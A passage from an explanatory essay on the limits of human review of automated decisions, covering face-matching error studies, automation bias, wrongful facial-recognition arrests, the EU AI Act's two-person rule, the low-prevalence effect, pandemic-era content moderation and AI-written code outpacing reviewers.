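An interval of 26 to 42 is useful to a biologist but far too wide to show that the system has merged two sisters into one person. To detect that, the family can sample pairs of pictures from a single album. If a tenth of the pictures in Ana's album show Bea, a random pair shows two different girls 18% of the time, and checking 16 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one such pair. Anyone who knows the girls could get the same chance of finding the error by checking 29 single pictures.

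### Complaints, second opinions and novelty detectors

People affected by an error sometimes report it without anyone having to search for it. Attenberg and colleagues contrast credit card fraud, which the customer will eventually notice, with a hate speech page that a classifier has passed as harmless, which the company may never hear about. Bea may notice that she has hardly any pictures from last winter and complain, but a baby or a great-aunt who never opens the library can't. The number of complaints therefore depends on both how many results are wrong and who sees them.

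A second classifier can flag pictures on which it disagrees with the first, but it can't flag mistakes that both make, which is also true of NELL's components. Two classifiers trained on black dogs and white cats will probably both call a white dog a cat. A second system is more useful if it was trained on different data. *amc* suggests having language models look through papers that people rejected, to find any that belonged in the bibliography.

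Novelty detectors look for inputs unlike the training data. Lakkaraju and colleagues tried two simple versions, which sent people the accepted pictures farthest from the training pictures. Both did worse than the guided search, even though only they could use the training data. A white dog may look similar to the white cats in the training set, even if the set contains no white dogs.

In the photo library, a novelty detector is most useful early on. If it flags any face more than 0.30 from the nearest one in its group, it catches Bea's first misfiled picture on the toy line. If nobody responds to the flag and the picture stays in the group, the detector won't flag her next one.

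## When the reviewer gets it wrong

A reviewer can give a wrong answer even when the software asks about the right picture. The uncle's "yes" to a picture of Bea under Ana's name, for example, can spread to other pictures as a false must-link. How often reviewers make mistakes depends heavily on whether they know the face.

### Familiar and unfamiliar faces

The girls' mother has seen Bea laughing, ill, asleep and in different kinds of light. She knows how much Bea's face varies, so a dim picture only has to fit within that range for her to recognize Bea. Someone comparing two photographs of a stranger lacks that knowledge, so if the chin looks longer in one, the cause could be a different person, a different lens or ten years of ageing.

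*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) reports that matching photographs is trivially easy when people know the face, but that average accuracy with strangers is often only 70% to 80%. Guessing would give 50% on a test with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs. Doing the task for a living doesn't necessarily help. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. On tests with photographs alone, they did no better than students, although some officers were very accurate.

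A family photo library is one of the best cases for human review because the reviewers know nearly everyone in it, whereas police and passport staff mostly check strangers.

### Choosing from a list of lookalikes

Many face-recognition systems give the user a candidate list, the faces in a database that look most like the face being searched for. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists like those Australian passport staff use to catch applicants who already hold a passport under another name. Software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar to each applicant. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that none of the eight matched.

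In the first experiment, 36 students were right on 45.1% of the lists for adults, 41.1% for adolescents and 39.0% for children. The second experiment compared three groups, who had 18 seconds for each list:

| Group | People | Lists answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

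Answering "none of these" every time would have scored 50%, higher than the review staff's score, but would have missed every fraud. The staff had worked at the passport office for an average of eight years, but length of service was unrelated to accuracy in either professional group. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

The task is hard because a search of a million faces finds strangers who look far more like the applicant than anyone a researcher could find in a small collection. In an earlier benchmark, the same software had put the right person in the top eight about 90% of the time. White and colleagues argue that such figures should be roughly halved to account for mistakes by the people who review the lists. That estimate applies to their test conditions, where the applicant was in half the lists, but real fraud is much rarer.

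### When the machine answers first

The participants in those experiments saw candidate faces but no answer about whether they matched. Many systems also show the reviewer an answer, which introduces automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough independent checking.

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) gave 376 volunteers a paper booklet with 12 difficult pairs of faces and analysed the answers of 343. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", and read that it came from either a computer or a human. For every pair, the researchers showed "same" to half of these volunteers and "different" to the other half, so the labels carried no information about the right answer.

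To see what the labels changed, the researchers used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell the faces apart from how readily they say "same". Let $H$ be the share of same-person pairs that people call "same", and $F$ the share of different-person pairs that they call "same". Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(z(H) + z(F)\bigr)$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination. A lower $c$ means that less resemblance is enough for a "same".

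| Label on the pair | $H$ | $F$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The differences in $d'$ are within the margin of error, but the gap in $c$ between the two labels is not. People looked at the faces about as carefully as before but accepted a different degree of resemblance, so telling them to pay more attention may not help much.

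Labels attributed to a human shifted volunteers' answers as much as labels attributed to a computer, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement than said they distrusted computers. Some apparent automation bias may be deference to any earlier verdict. If so, a second human reviewer who sees the first one's answer is open to the same influence.

Half the labels in that study were wrong, which would be a very poor error rate for a real system. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, used a simulated system that was right on 92.3% of pairs and told participants how accurate it was. Each of the 129 participants looked at a pair for between two and ten seconds, gave an answer, saw the system's answer and then gave a final one.

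Accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9% with the system's help, and would have been higher still if nobody had overruled it. According to the published counts, people switched to the system's answer in 1,513 of the 9,288 cases where it was right (16%), and dropped a correct answer for its wrong one in 138 of the 774 cases where it was wrong (18%). These rates were about the same, so people gained overall only because the system was usually right.

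These participants were untrained, could no longer see the faces when the verdict appeared, and each had only six system errors to catch. But Mueller and colleagues left the faces on the screen and used a system that made no errors on their pairs, and still no participant got every pair right. Participants who saw only "match" or "mismatch" leaned further towards "match" than those who saw a similarity score, and were overconfident on difficult pairs. People also seem to be more influenced by the system when the task is harder. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that a verdict had more effect on people's judgements when the faces wore masks.

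A police officer in Reno, Nevada, deferred to a facial recognition match despite evidence that it was wrong. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* describes how a casino's software matched Jason Killinger in 2023 with a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger had several identity documents on him, including a driving licence with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's. The officer suspected that Killinger was conspiring with somebody at the licensing department and arrested him. The officer later testified that the arrest should never have happened.

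### When people and software make different mistakes

A reviewer doesn't have to be more accurate than the software to be useful, as long as the two go wrong on different pictures. Suppose that software gets 50 of 1,000 pairs wrong and a person gets 100 wrong:

| Overlap of the errors | Only software wrong | Only person wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 45 | 95 | 5 |
| Half the software's errors fool the person | 25 | 75 | 25 |
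| All the software's errors fool the person | 0 | 50 | 50 |

If their errors are independent, the person and the software disagree on 140 pairs. If a careful third check settles all of those, only five errors remain. In the last row, they disagree on 50 pairs and the software is right every time, so the review finds none of the software's mistakes. In any row, if the person overrules the software whenever they disagree, the person's own 100 errors remain. The gain therefore comes from rechecking the pairs on which they disagree.

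Estévez-Almenzara, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, measured the overlap between human and machine errors. They ran two face-recognition systems on 5,460 pairs, then showed people all 363 pairs that at least one system had got wrong and 180 that both had got right. One White, one Black and one Asian participant judged each pair, and the researchers averaged their answers.

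| Error | First system | Second system | Both systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called two people the same person | 71 | 88 | 33 |
| Called one person two different people | 160 | 181 | 104 |
| All errors | 231 | 269 | 137 |

If the two systems' errors were independent, both systems would be wrong on only about 11 pairs. They were both wrong on 137, twelve times as many. The two had trained on the same collection of celebrity pictures, so one was a poor check on the other.

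People did much better as a check on at least one kind of error. Of the 126 pairs of different people that at least one system had wrongly matched, the panels wrongly matched only six. They were much worse at recognising the same person in two pictures, and got about 30% of those pairs wrong. Most of their mistakes were on pairs that a system had also missed.

A 5% error rate on false matches is far lower than that of the passport staff, who got half their lists wrong. The choice of faces probably explains most of the difference. Some of the pairs that the systems had wrongly matched showed people who visibly differed in sex or ethnic appearance, and the panels were less confident when sex and ethnic appearance were similar. White and colleagues' lists held only the closest lookalikes in a national database. Averaging three answers also removes some individual mistakes. Human review can therefore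 catch obvious false matches but still miss the plausible ones that a search of a large database tends to produce.

### Two arrests in Detroit

In 2018, somebody stole several watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* recounts that officers sent a blurry still from the store's surveillance video to the Michigan State Police. Their search returned the photograph on Robert Williams's expired driving licence as a possible match.

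The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which gives Williams's side of the case, describes the check that followed. Detective Donald Bussa put Williams's current licence photograph in an array with five others and showed them to a security consultant for the store. The consultant hadn't witnessed the theft and could compare the photographs only with the store's camera footage. According to the complaint, detectives took no statements from people who had been in the store and collected no fingerprints or DNA. They also didn't establish that Williams had been on his way home from work outside Detroit at the time. Police arrested him in January 2020 and held him for 30 hours.

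Michael Oliver was arrested earlier, in July 2019, though his case became public later. A teacher had been filming a fight near a school when a young man reached into the teacher's car and grabbed the phone. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit* describes the image police used for the search as a distorted still that didn't clearly show the man's face. The software returned Oliver as a possible match, and he spent more than two days in jail.

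The best evidence in Oliver's favour was the tattoos on his arms. Engadget reports that none are visible on the man in the video. When his attorney showed photographs of him to the victim and an assistant prosecutor, both agreed that police had the wrong man, and a judge dismissed the case. An article in the AI Incident Database names Bussa as the detective in this case too, and says the department had no written policy on using face recognition.

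In both cases the check depended on the match it was meant to test. Software picks someone from a large database because he resembles the thief. If police then put his picture among five others, a viewer who looks for the best likeness will tend to choose him, guilty or not. On its facial recognition page, the ACLU of Michigan calls this a "rigged lineup" and says that it lies behind every wrongful arrest in Detroit involving the technology. Records of where Williams was, or a look at Oliver's arms, would have provided independent evidence.

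Williams settled with the city in 2024. The Root's *How This Detroit Man’s Lawsuit Could Change Police Use of Facial Recognition* reports that Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed to review its face-recognition cases from 2017 to 2023. According to the ACLU of Michigan, police may no longer arrest anyone based solely on a match or on a photo lineup that directly follows one. Examiners must disclose anything that makes a search less reliable, and officers must take training.

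All these terms concern what police do with a match. They don't change the matching software or feed the error back into it, so if an officer ran the same blurry still through the same software and database, it could return Williams again.

### Later cases

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026, most of them of Black people. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* reported at least 15 in June. In September, Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* quoted a figure of at least 16 from Clare Garvie of the Policing Project. The recent lawsuits concern arrests from 2024 and 2025, and the counts probably also differ in what they include,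 so the rise doesn't mean there were seven new arrests in six months.

One of those lawsuits comes from Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother who spent nearly six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. According to her complaint, the detective in Fargo didn't check her travel or financial records and ignored her neck tattoo, which the thief lacked. Police in neighbouring West Fargo reportedly had the same match but declined to seek charges because nothing else supported it.

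A written rule doesn't guarantee that anyone follows it. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) covers the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for check fraud in 2024. He later showed that he hadn't been at the bank. He alleges in his complaint that department policy already treated a face recognition match as only a lead. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit go ahead and wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

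Detroit had also tightened its rules well before the settlement. After Oliver's arrest, it limited searches to violent crimes and required a second analyst and a supervisor to approve a match before it went to a detective. Police still arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking in 2023. She was eight months pregnant, but the woman in the surveillance footage wasn't pregnant. Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues* reports that the department blamed the photo lineup and changed its procedures again.

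### The case for human checking

Lawsuits show only the checks that failed. When an analyst rejects a match, nobody is jailed because of it and the case goes unreported. There must be many such cases, because at least seven of the eight faces on a typical candidate list are wrong and somebody has to reject them. West Fargo's decision on Lipps is a rare public example, known only because another department acted on the same match.

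The Federation of American Scientists' report also lists successes, including 2,878 arrests by New York police in their first five years of using face recognition. Those figures support its use as a source of leads, but they can't show how many wrong matches officers caught or how many of the people arrested were guilty.

The best measured evidence for human checking comes from Estévez-Almenzara and colleagues, whose panels rejected 120 of the 126 false matches. The researchers also estimated the effect of having people review the most doubtful pairs first, starting with those on which the two systems disagreed. With a tenth of the effort of checking everything, this would correct 148 errors and raise accuracy by about three percentage points from 93.5%. The same effort without that ordering would correct 27 errors.

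The gain is less impressive than it sounds, because the starting point seems to count a pair as wrong if either system got it wrong. The better system alone made 231 errors (95.8% accuracy). Subtracting 148 from the combined 363 errors leaves 215, so two systems and a team of reviewers ended up with only 16 fewer errors than one system without reviewers. The ordering clearly worked and would be worth testing on a stronger starting point.

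### Better ways to ask

One remedy is to have the reviewer answer before seeing the software's answer. The library could show the dim picture and ask "Who is this?" instead of "Is this Ana?". Hua and colleagues' participants also answered first, but many still gave up correct answers once they saw the software's. The first answer therefore has to count toward the final decision. Howard and colleagues suggest that a third party could combine the examiner's independent answer with the software's, and Hua and colleagues cite earlier research in which such statistical combinations outperformed both people and software.

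Using two reviewers helps if they work independently. Howard and colleagues' volunteers wrongly matched 19% of different-person pairs when they saw no label. If two such reviewers both had to say "same", and their errors were independent, the rate would fall to 3.6%. They would also accept fewer true matches, 49% instead of 70%. Requiring both to agree may therefore make sense before an arrest but not in a search for a missing child.

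It is optimistic to assume that reviewers err independently, since a good lookalike fools most people. Suppose reviewers are always right on half the pairs, and each has a 38% chance of being wrong on any pair in the other half. The average error rate is still 19%, but both reviewers are now wrong on 7.2% of pairs, twice as many as if their errors were independent. High agreement between reviewers, as in the Norwegian census, can't rule out such shared mistakes.

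A system can also let reviewers answer "unsure", as Google's photo app does. Hua and colleagues' participants marked a quarter of their first answers as guesses, and 57.1% of those were right. Leaving out the guesses would raise accuracy only from 65.3% to 68.1%, because people who said "definitely" were still wrong 26% of the time. The option helps more when reviewers can use it to reject a poor picture before the search. According to the Federation of American Scientists' report, Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a search with a grainy photograph of a hooded, half-hidden face. An examiner who could refuse to search with that photograph might have spared him the jail time.

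Specialist examiners did best of any group here, scoring 21 percentage points above ordinary passport staff. The study included only seven of them, however, and couldn't separate the effects of training from natural ability. They chose the wrong face less often than other people but overlooked the right one just as often, so they may be better suited to preventing wrongful arrests than to finding fraud. White and colleagues recommend choosing staff by testing them, since years of service don't predict performance.

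### The two-person rule in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, it also prohibits an organisation from acting on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

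Remote identification means finding out who somebody is by comparing them with a database, without their active involvement and usually at a distance. Searching the database with a still from a shop's camera would count. The rule doesn't apply to systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a passport gate or a phone lock.

"Separately" suggests two judgements rather than one joint decision, but the article doesn't require either person to judge before seeing the system's answer. Under the Act's preamble, one of the two can be the person operating the system, and recording the two verifications in the system's logs could be enough. An organisation could then comply even if both people had read "match" on the screen before judging. Howard and colleagues' volunteers accepted more false matches in that condition.

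The two-person requirement also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. It doesn't apply there if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, so a member state could exempt the kind of police search that went wrong in Detroit. A separate provision of the Act would still stop police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of a search through recorded footage.

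These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). For remote biometric identification, they now apply from 2 December 2027.

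## What happens when human attention runs short

Having two people verify every match doubles the work, and even a single check takes someone's time. The last premise of the argument for human review is that people have enough attention to keep it up. Attention can run short because nobody has the job of responding, more cases arrive than people can handle, reviewers spend too little time on each case, or their concentration fades.

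In a family photo library, usually nobody is responsible for reviewing the software's guesses. The owner swipes away each "Same person?" prompt, and hiring more reviewers isn't an option. NELL's team avoided this problem by making review a regular task. In a home library, the outcome depends largely on how the software handles an unanswered prompt. If it files Bea's dim picture under Ana while it waits, ignoring the prompt has the same effect as answering "yes", and more of Bea's pictures can end up under Ana. The software can prevent this by keeping the picture out of both groups until somebody answers, but then nobody can find it under either name.

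### How many people it takes

Suppose a service makes a million predictions a day, flags 2% of them for review, and reviewers spend 30 seconds on each. That is 20,000 cases and about 167 hours of work a day. If each reviewer does six productive hours a day, the service needs 28 reviewers. If it runs seven days a week and each reviewer works five, it needs about 39, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave.

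With 14 reviewers instead of 28, the company can check only about 10,000 of the 20,000 flagged cases a day at 30 seconds each. It has to let a backlog grow, lower the review threshold so that the software flags fewer cases, or give each case 15 seconds. In a hypothetical example, the 20,000 flagged cases contain 4,000 errors, and 2,800 of those are in the half with the lowest confidence scores. Reviewers catch 90% of the errors in the cases they check when they spend 30 seconds on each case, and 70% when they spend 15 seconds.

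| Response | Cases checked that day | Errors corrected | Errors wrongly confirmed | Errors nobody has checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full staff | 20,000 | 3,600 | 400 | 0 |
| Half the staff, growing backlog | 10,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Half the staff, lower threshold | 10,000 | 2,520 | 280 | 1,200 |
| Half the staff, 15 seconds per case | 20,000 | 2,800 | 1,200 | 0 |

A backlog delays corrections. The queue grows by almost 10,000 cases a day, so after 30 days a new case waits about a month. If the mistake in that case affects 40 new pictures a day, the system repeats it nearly 1,200 times before anyone corrects the first error.

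Lowering the threshold lets reviewers correct more errors per hour, but the errors they no longer see have similar scores and may have the same cause. If dim pictures of Bea score between the new threshold and the old one, reviewers never see them, and the classifier gets no corrections for them. Checking a random half of the cases flagged under the old threshold would correct fewer errors that day but would still turn up some pictures of Bea. That may be better if the aim is to stop a repeated error and a few corrections are enough.

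Shorter reviews do best in the table only because of the 70% figure, which is invented. They also leave 1,200 wrong predictions that a person has approved. If the developer retrains the classifier on reviewed cases, those errors enter the training data as human labels. People in a hurry also rely more on the machine's answer, as Hua and colleagues found in a study using faces.

### Why a better system can be harder to review

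People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did.

If reviewers of 20,000 flagged cases a day missed errors at the same rates, the results would be:

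| Share of flagged cases that are wrong | Errors | Missed | Found | Review time per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000 | 700 | 9,300 | About 1 minute |
| 1% | 200 | 60 | 140 | About 71 minutes |

The better system still results in far fewer missed errors, 60 instead of 700. But each error it makes is about four times as likely to get past the reviewer. A manager who sees reviewers spend more than an hour for every error they find also has a good reason to cut the review team.

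Looking for tools is only loosely similar to checking a classifier. The face-matching experiments in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected* (Papesh and Goldinger, 2014) are closer. According to Mueller and colleagues, participants missed 25% of the mismatched faces when half the pairs were mismatches and nearly 50% when only a tenth were. But *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* calls the results for faces mixed and cites two studies that found no significant difference, one of which had mismatches in only 2% of pairs. It also says that nobody knows how rarity affects people who can see a machine's answer, which is the normal situation in human review.

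Experience doesn't seem to remove the problem. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) reports that security professionals also fail to detect fake IDs when they are rare. The best comparison comes from a breast-screening study, because radiologists read the same cancers in both settings. They missed 30% of the cancers when these were mixed into ordinary clinical work and 12% when cancers were common, according to the summary *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The effect can be even larger for extremely rare items. Players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

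Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *You shall not pass*, a study of fake IDs, describes two main explanations. People may stop looking too early, or they may see the right cue but want more evidence before acting. The second explanation matches the criterion $c$ from signal detection theory. Someone who has just confirmed 99 pictures of Ana needs stronger evidence to call the next one Bea. That is sensible if the aim is to be right as often as possible, but a reviewer's job is to find the exceptions. Based on tests with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler cause in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

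Concentration also fades over time. Mueller and colleagues cite research going back to Mackworth's studies of vigilance, or sustained attention, in which people missed more and more rare signals as a session went on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* cautions that the signals in those experiments appeared only briefly, whereas a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A picture in a photo library also stays on the screen, so a tired reviewer can at least look again.

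*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 essay about industrial plants by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes the wider problem. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to people, who lose the practice that would have prepared them. In the photo library, if the classifier improved, the family would no longer have to check portraits taken in good light. They would see mostly dim pictures of the two sisters, which are the hardest to judge.

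### Remedies that researchers have tested

Most attempts to counter the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments by Wolfe's group. Making people answer more slowly didn't help, and neither did having two people search together. The only thing that worked was interrupting the ordinary work with bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. This also caused more false alarms, which in a photo library would mean moving a real picture of Ana to Bea.

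A gentler version scatters known errors through the work and tells reviewers afterwards whether they caught them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that this reduced the effect when people searched for a letter T among Ls. When there were two kinds of rare target, people improved most on the kind that was planted more often. Planting pictures of Bea in Ana's album might therefore help the family find more pictures of Bea, but do little to help them notice an undiscovered mix-up between two cousins.

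Planted errors also take up reviewers' time. If 1% of the 20,000 flagged cases are wrong, raising that share to 10% takes 2,000 planted errors, which add nearly 17 hours of work a day, enough for about three more people. In return, the company gets a running estimate of how many errors its reviewers miss. The software must remove the planted errors before the classifier trains on anything. In breast screening, the money may be better spent on a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases with known cancers didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

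Other remedies are less demanding. According to the same study, some misses occur because people get into the habit of answering "nothing there" and press the button too fast. People can catch these mistakes if review software lets them change their last answer, so it should have an undo button. Rewards can also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets better when rewards differed between targets than when every target earned the same reward. Rarity still had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted.

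Breaks and rotation between tasks are the obvious ways to counter fading concentration, but they take up working time. A ten-minute break in each of the six productive hours leaves five hours of work, so the service would need 34 people instead of 28.

### When YouTube and Facebook sent their reviewers home

In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent content reviewers home because of the Covid-19 pandemic, which left far fewer people to check what the companies' software flagged.

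YouTube's software normally sends videos that may break the rules to human reviewers, who clear millions of them every quarter. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company had to choose between removing only as many videos as the remaining reviewers could check and letting the software remove videos without review, knowing that some would be harmless. It chose the second, and accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety in particular. In most cases it didn't issue strikes, the penalties that count against a channel, for videos no person had checked. It also assigned extra resources to appeals.

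The figures for late 2019 come from Android Central's *YouTube removed nearly 6 million videos for violations in a three-month period*, and those for 2020 come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020). Both outlets took their figures from YouTube's own reports.

| | October–December 2019 | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.9 million | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
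| Removals appealed | 109,000 | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 23,000 | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 22% | 25% | 50% |

Reinstatements on YouTube nearly quadrupled between the first and second quarters of 2020, while removals nearly doubled. This is consistent with the software making more mistakes without people to check it, as YouTube had predicted. Removals increased most where the company had accepted lower accuracy. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000.

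The number of wrong removals is much harder to estimate. Creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals. Half of the appealed removals were wrong, and the same rate across all removals would mean 5.7 million wrongly removed videos. The true number was probably far lower, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a good case. It could still have been well above 161,000, because creators who hadn't received a strike had less reason to appeal. Checking a few hundred randomly chosen removals would have narrowed the range considerably.

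The quarterly figures don't line up exactly either, because an appeal or a reinstatement may concern a video removed in the previous quarter, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. The size of the increase in removals also depends on the starting point. YouTube's own post says removals more than doubled, which fits TheWrap's first-quarter figure of 5.6 million but not Tubefilter's 6.1 million. The increase was only 27% compared with the same quarter of 2019, when YouTube's reviewers were at work and it removed almost 9 million videos, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter*.

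The table shows that the number of pieces of content Facebook acted on moved in opposite directions for suicide and self-injury and for hate speech. Facebook relies heavily on people to review posts about suicide and self-injury (Rosen, 2020, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*), and reviewers couldn't do this work at home because the material is too graphic (Facebook, 2020, *Press Call Transcript*). For hate speech, the company expanded its automated detection in several languages. The earliest figures in the table come from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* and Facebook's *CSER Data Snapshots* (2020), and the latest come from Rosen (2021), *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020*.

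| Quarter | Suicide and self-injury | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 5 million | 5.7 million |
| January–March 2020 | 1.7 million | 9.6 million |
| April–June 2020 | 911,000 | 22.5 million |
| July–September 2020 | 1.3 million | 22.1 million |
| October–December 2020 | 2.5 million | 26.9 million |

Rosen credits the rise in self-injury removals at the end of 2020 to increased reviewer capacity. On Instagram, which Facebook owns, these removals rose from 1.3 million to 3.4 million that quarter. The shortage of reviewers explains less of the earlier fall than it seems to, because the largest drop, from 5 million to 1.7 million, happened in a quarter when reviewers were at work until March. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* also shows that the company later revised some of its self-injury figures.

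A count of removals depends on how much harmful material people post, how well the software detects it and how many reviewers are available, and all three changed in 2020. Facebook's main measure of what it misses is prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. But it couldn't calculate prevalence for nudity or graphic violence that spring, because it had prioritized removing harmful content over measuring it. Measuring errors takes human attention, as correcting them does, so a company short of reviewers may also be unable to measure the effects of the shortage.

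Facebook also stopped offering appeals in many cases. The digital rights group EFF looked at posts that Instagram had removed as terrorist content. In the first quarter, users appealed about 8,100 of some 440,000 removals, and Instagram restored 500 posts after an appeal and 190 without one. In the second quarter, it removed more than 380,000 posts, received no appeals and restored 70. EFF concludes that many wrongly removed posts probably stayed down. This is plausible, but platforms can also find mistakes without appeals, as Facebook did when it restored 533,000 pieces of supposed terrorist content in the second quarter. Meta's *Restored content metric* notes that restoring a post doesn't always mean that removing it was a mistake.

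Tubefilter (2020) reported that by September YouTube was bringing reviewers back because its software wasn't as precise as people. YouTube also uses reviewers' decisions to train its software, but neither company's figures show whether its software repeated particular errors more often while the reviewers were away.

### When AI writes code faster than people can read it

YouTube and Facebook lost reviewers while new work continued to arrive. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that kept its reviewers while the amount of work tripled. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reads before the author merges it. The researchers analysed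 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

By the tenth month, when the company reached its goal, it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. People approved about half of all pull requests without a comment throughout the period. The share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to 84%.

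Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough idea of the change for every 100 pull requests in early 2025:

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, so reviewers hadn't slacked off. But about nine times as many changes were merged or closed without human review, and nearly three times as many were approved without comment. An approval without comment can mean that the reviewer read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, or hardly looked at it. Either way, it contains no correction that could help an AI tool avoid repeating a mistake.

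He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They describe the share of pull requests that developers merged as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85% according to a footnote. That change is significant because the share that developers didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. Even a flat rate would be weak evidence about quality, as the researchers point out, because the merge rate depends on how strict the reviewers are. If reviewers approve more changes without reading them, bad changes get merged along with good ones.

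Reverts, which undo a change after it has been merged, are better evidence, and their share of all pull requests fell slightly. If the new code had been breaking things right away, developers should have had to undo more of it. But somebody has to notice a fault before undoing the change that caused it, and fewer people were reading the code. This measure would also miss faults that show up after a year or that make the program harder to maintain.

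The study also found that at the April 2026 level of AI use, developers opened 2.6 times as many pull requests to fix bugs, compared with 1.8 times as many of all kinds. They may have been fixing old faults or new ones, and the researchers had no records that could distinguish the two. Developers were not especially likely to open a bug fix within two weeks of merging AI-written code, but this check would miss later fixes and fixes by other people.

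The study covers one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, so few other companies will have seen growth this fast. The researchers recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output. They also recommend deciding in advance which changes may go in without a human check, so that this doesn't depend on the size of the backlog.

### Sharing out a fixed number of hours

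Chow's rule compares the cost of a check with the cost of an error, as if the company could always buy another check. With a fixed number of hours, checking one picture means not checking another. If a review takes $t$ minutes, a sensible ranking is the expected saving per minute of review:

$$\frac{(1-s)\,C_e}{t}$$

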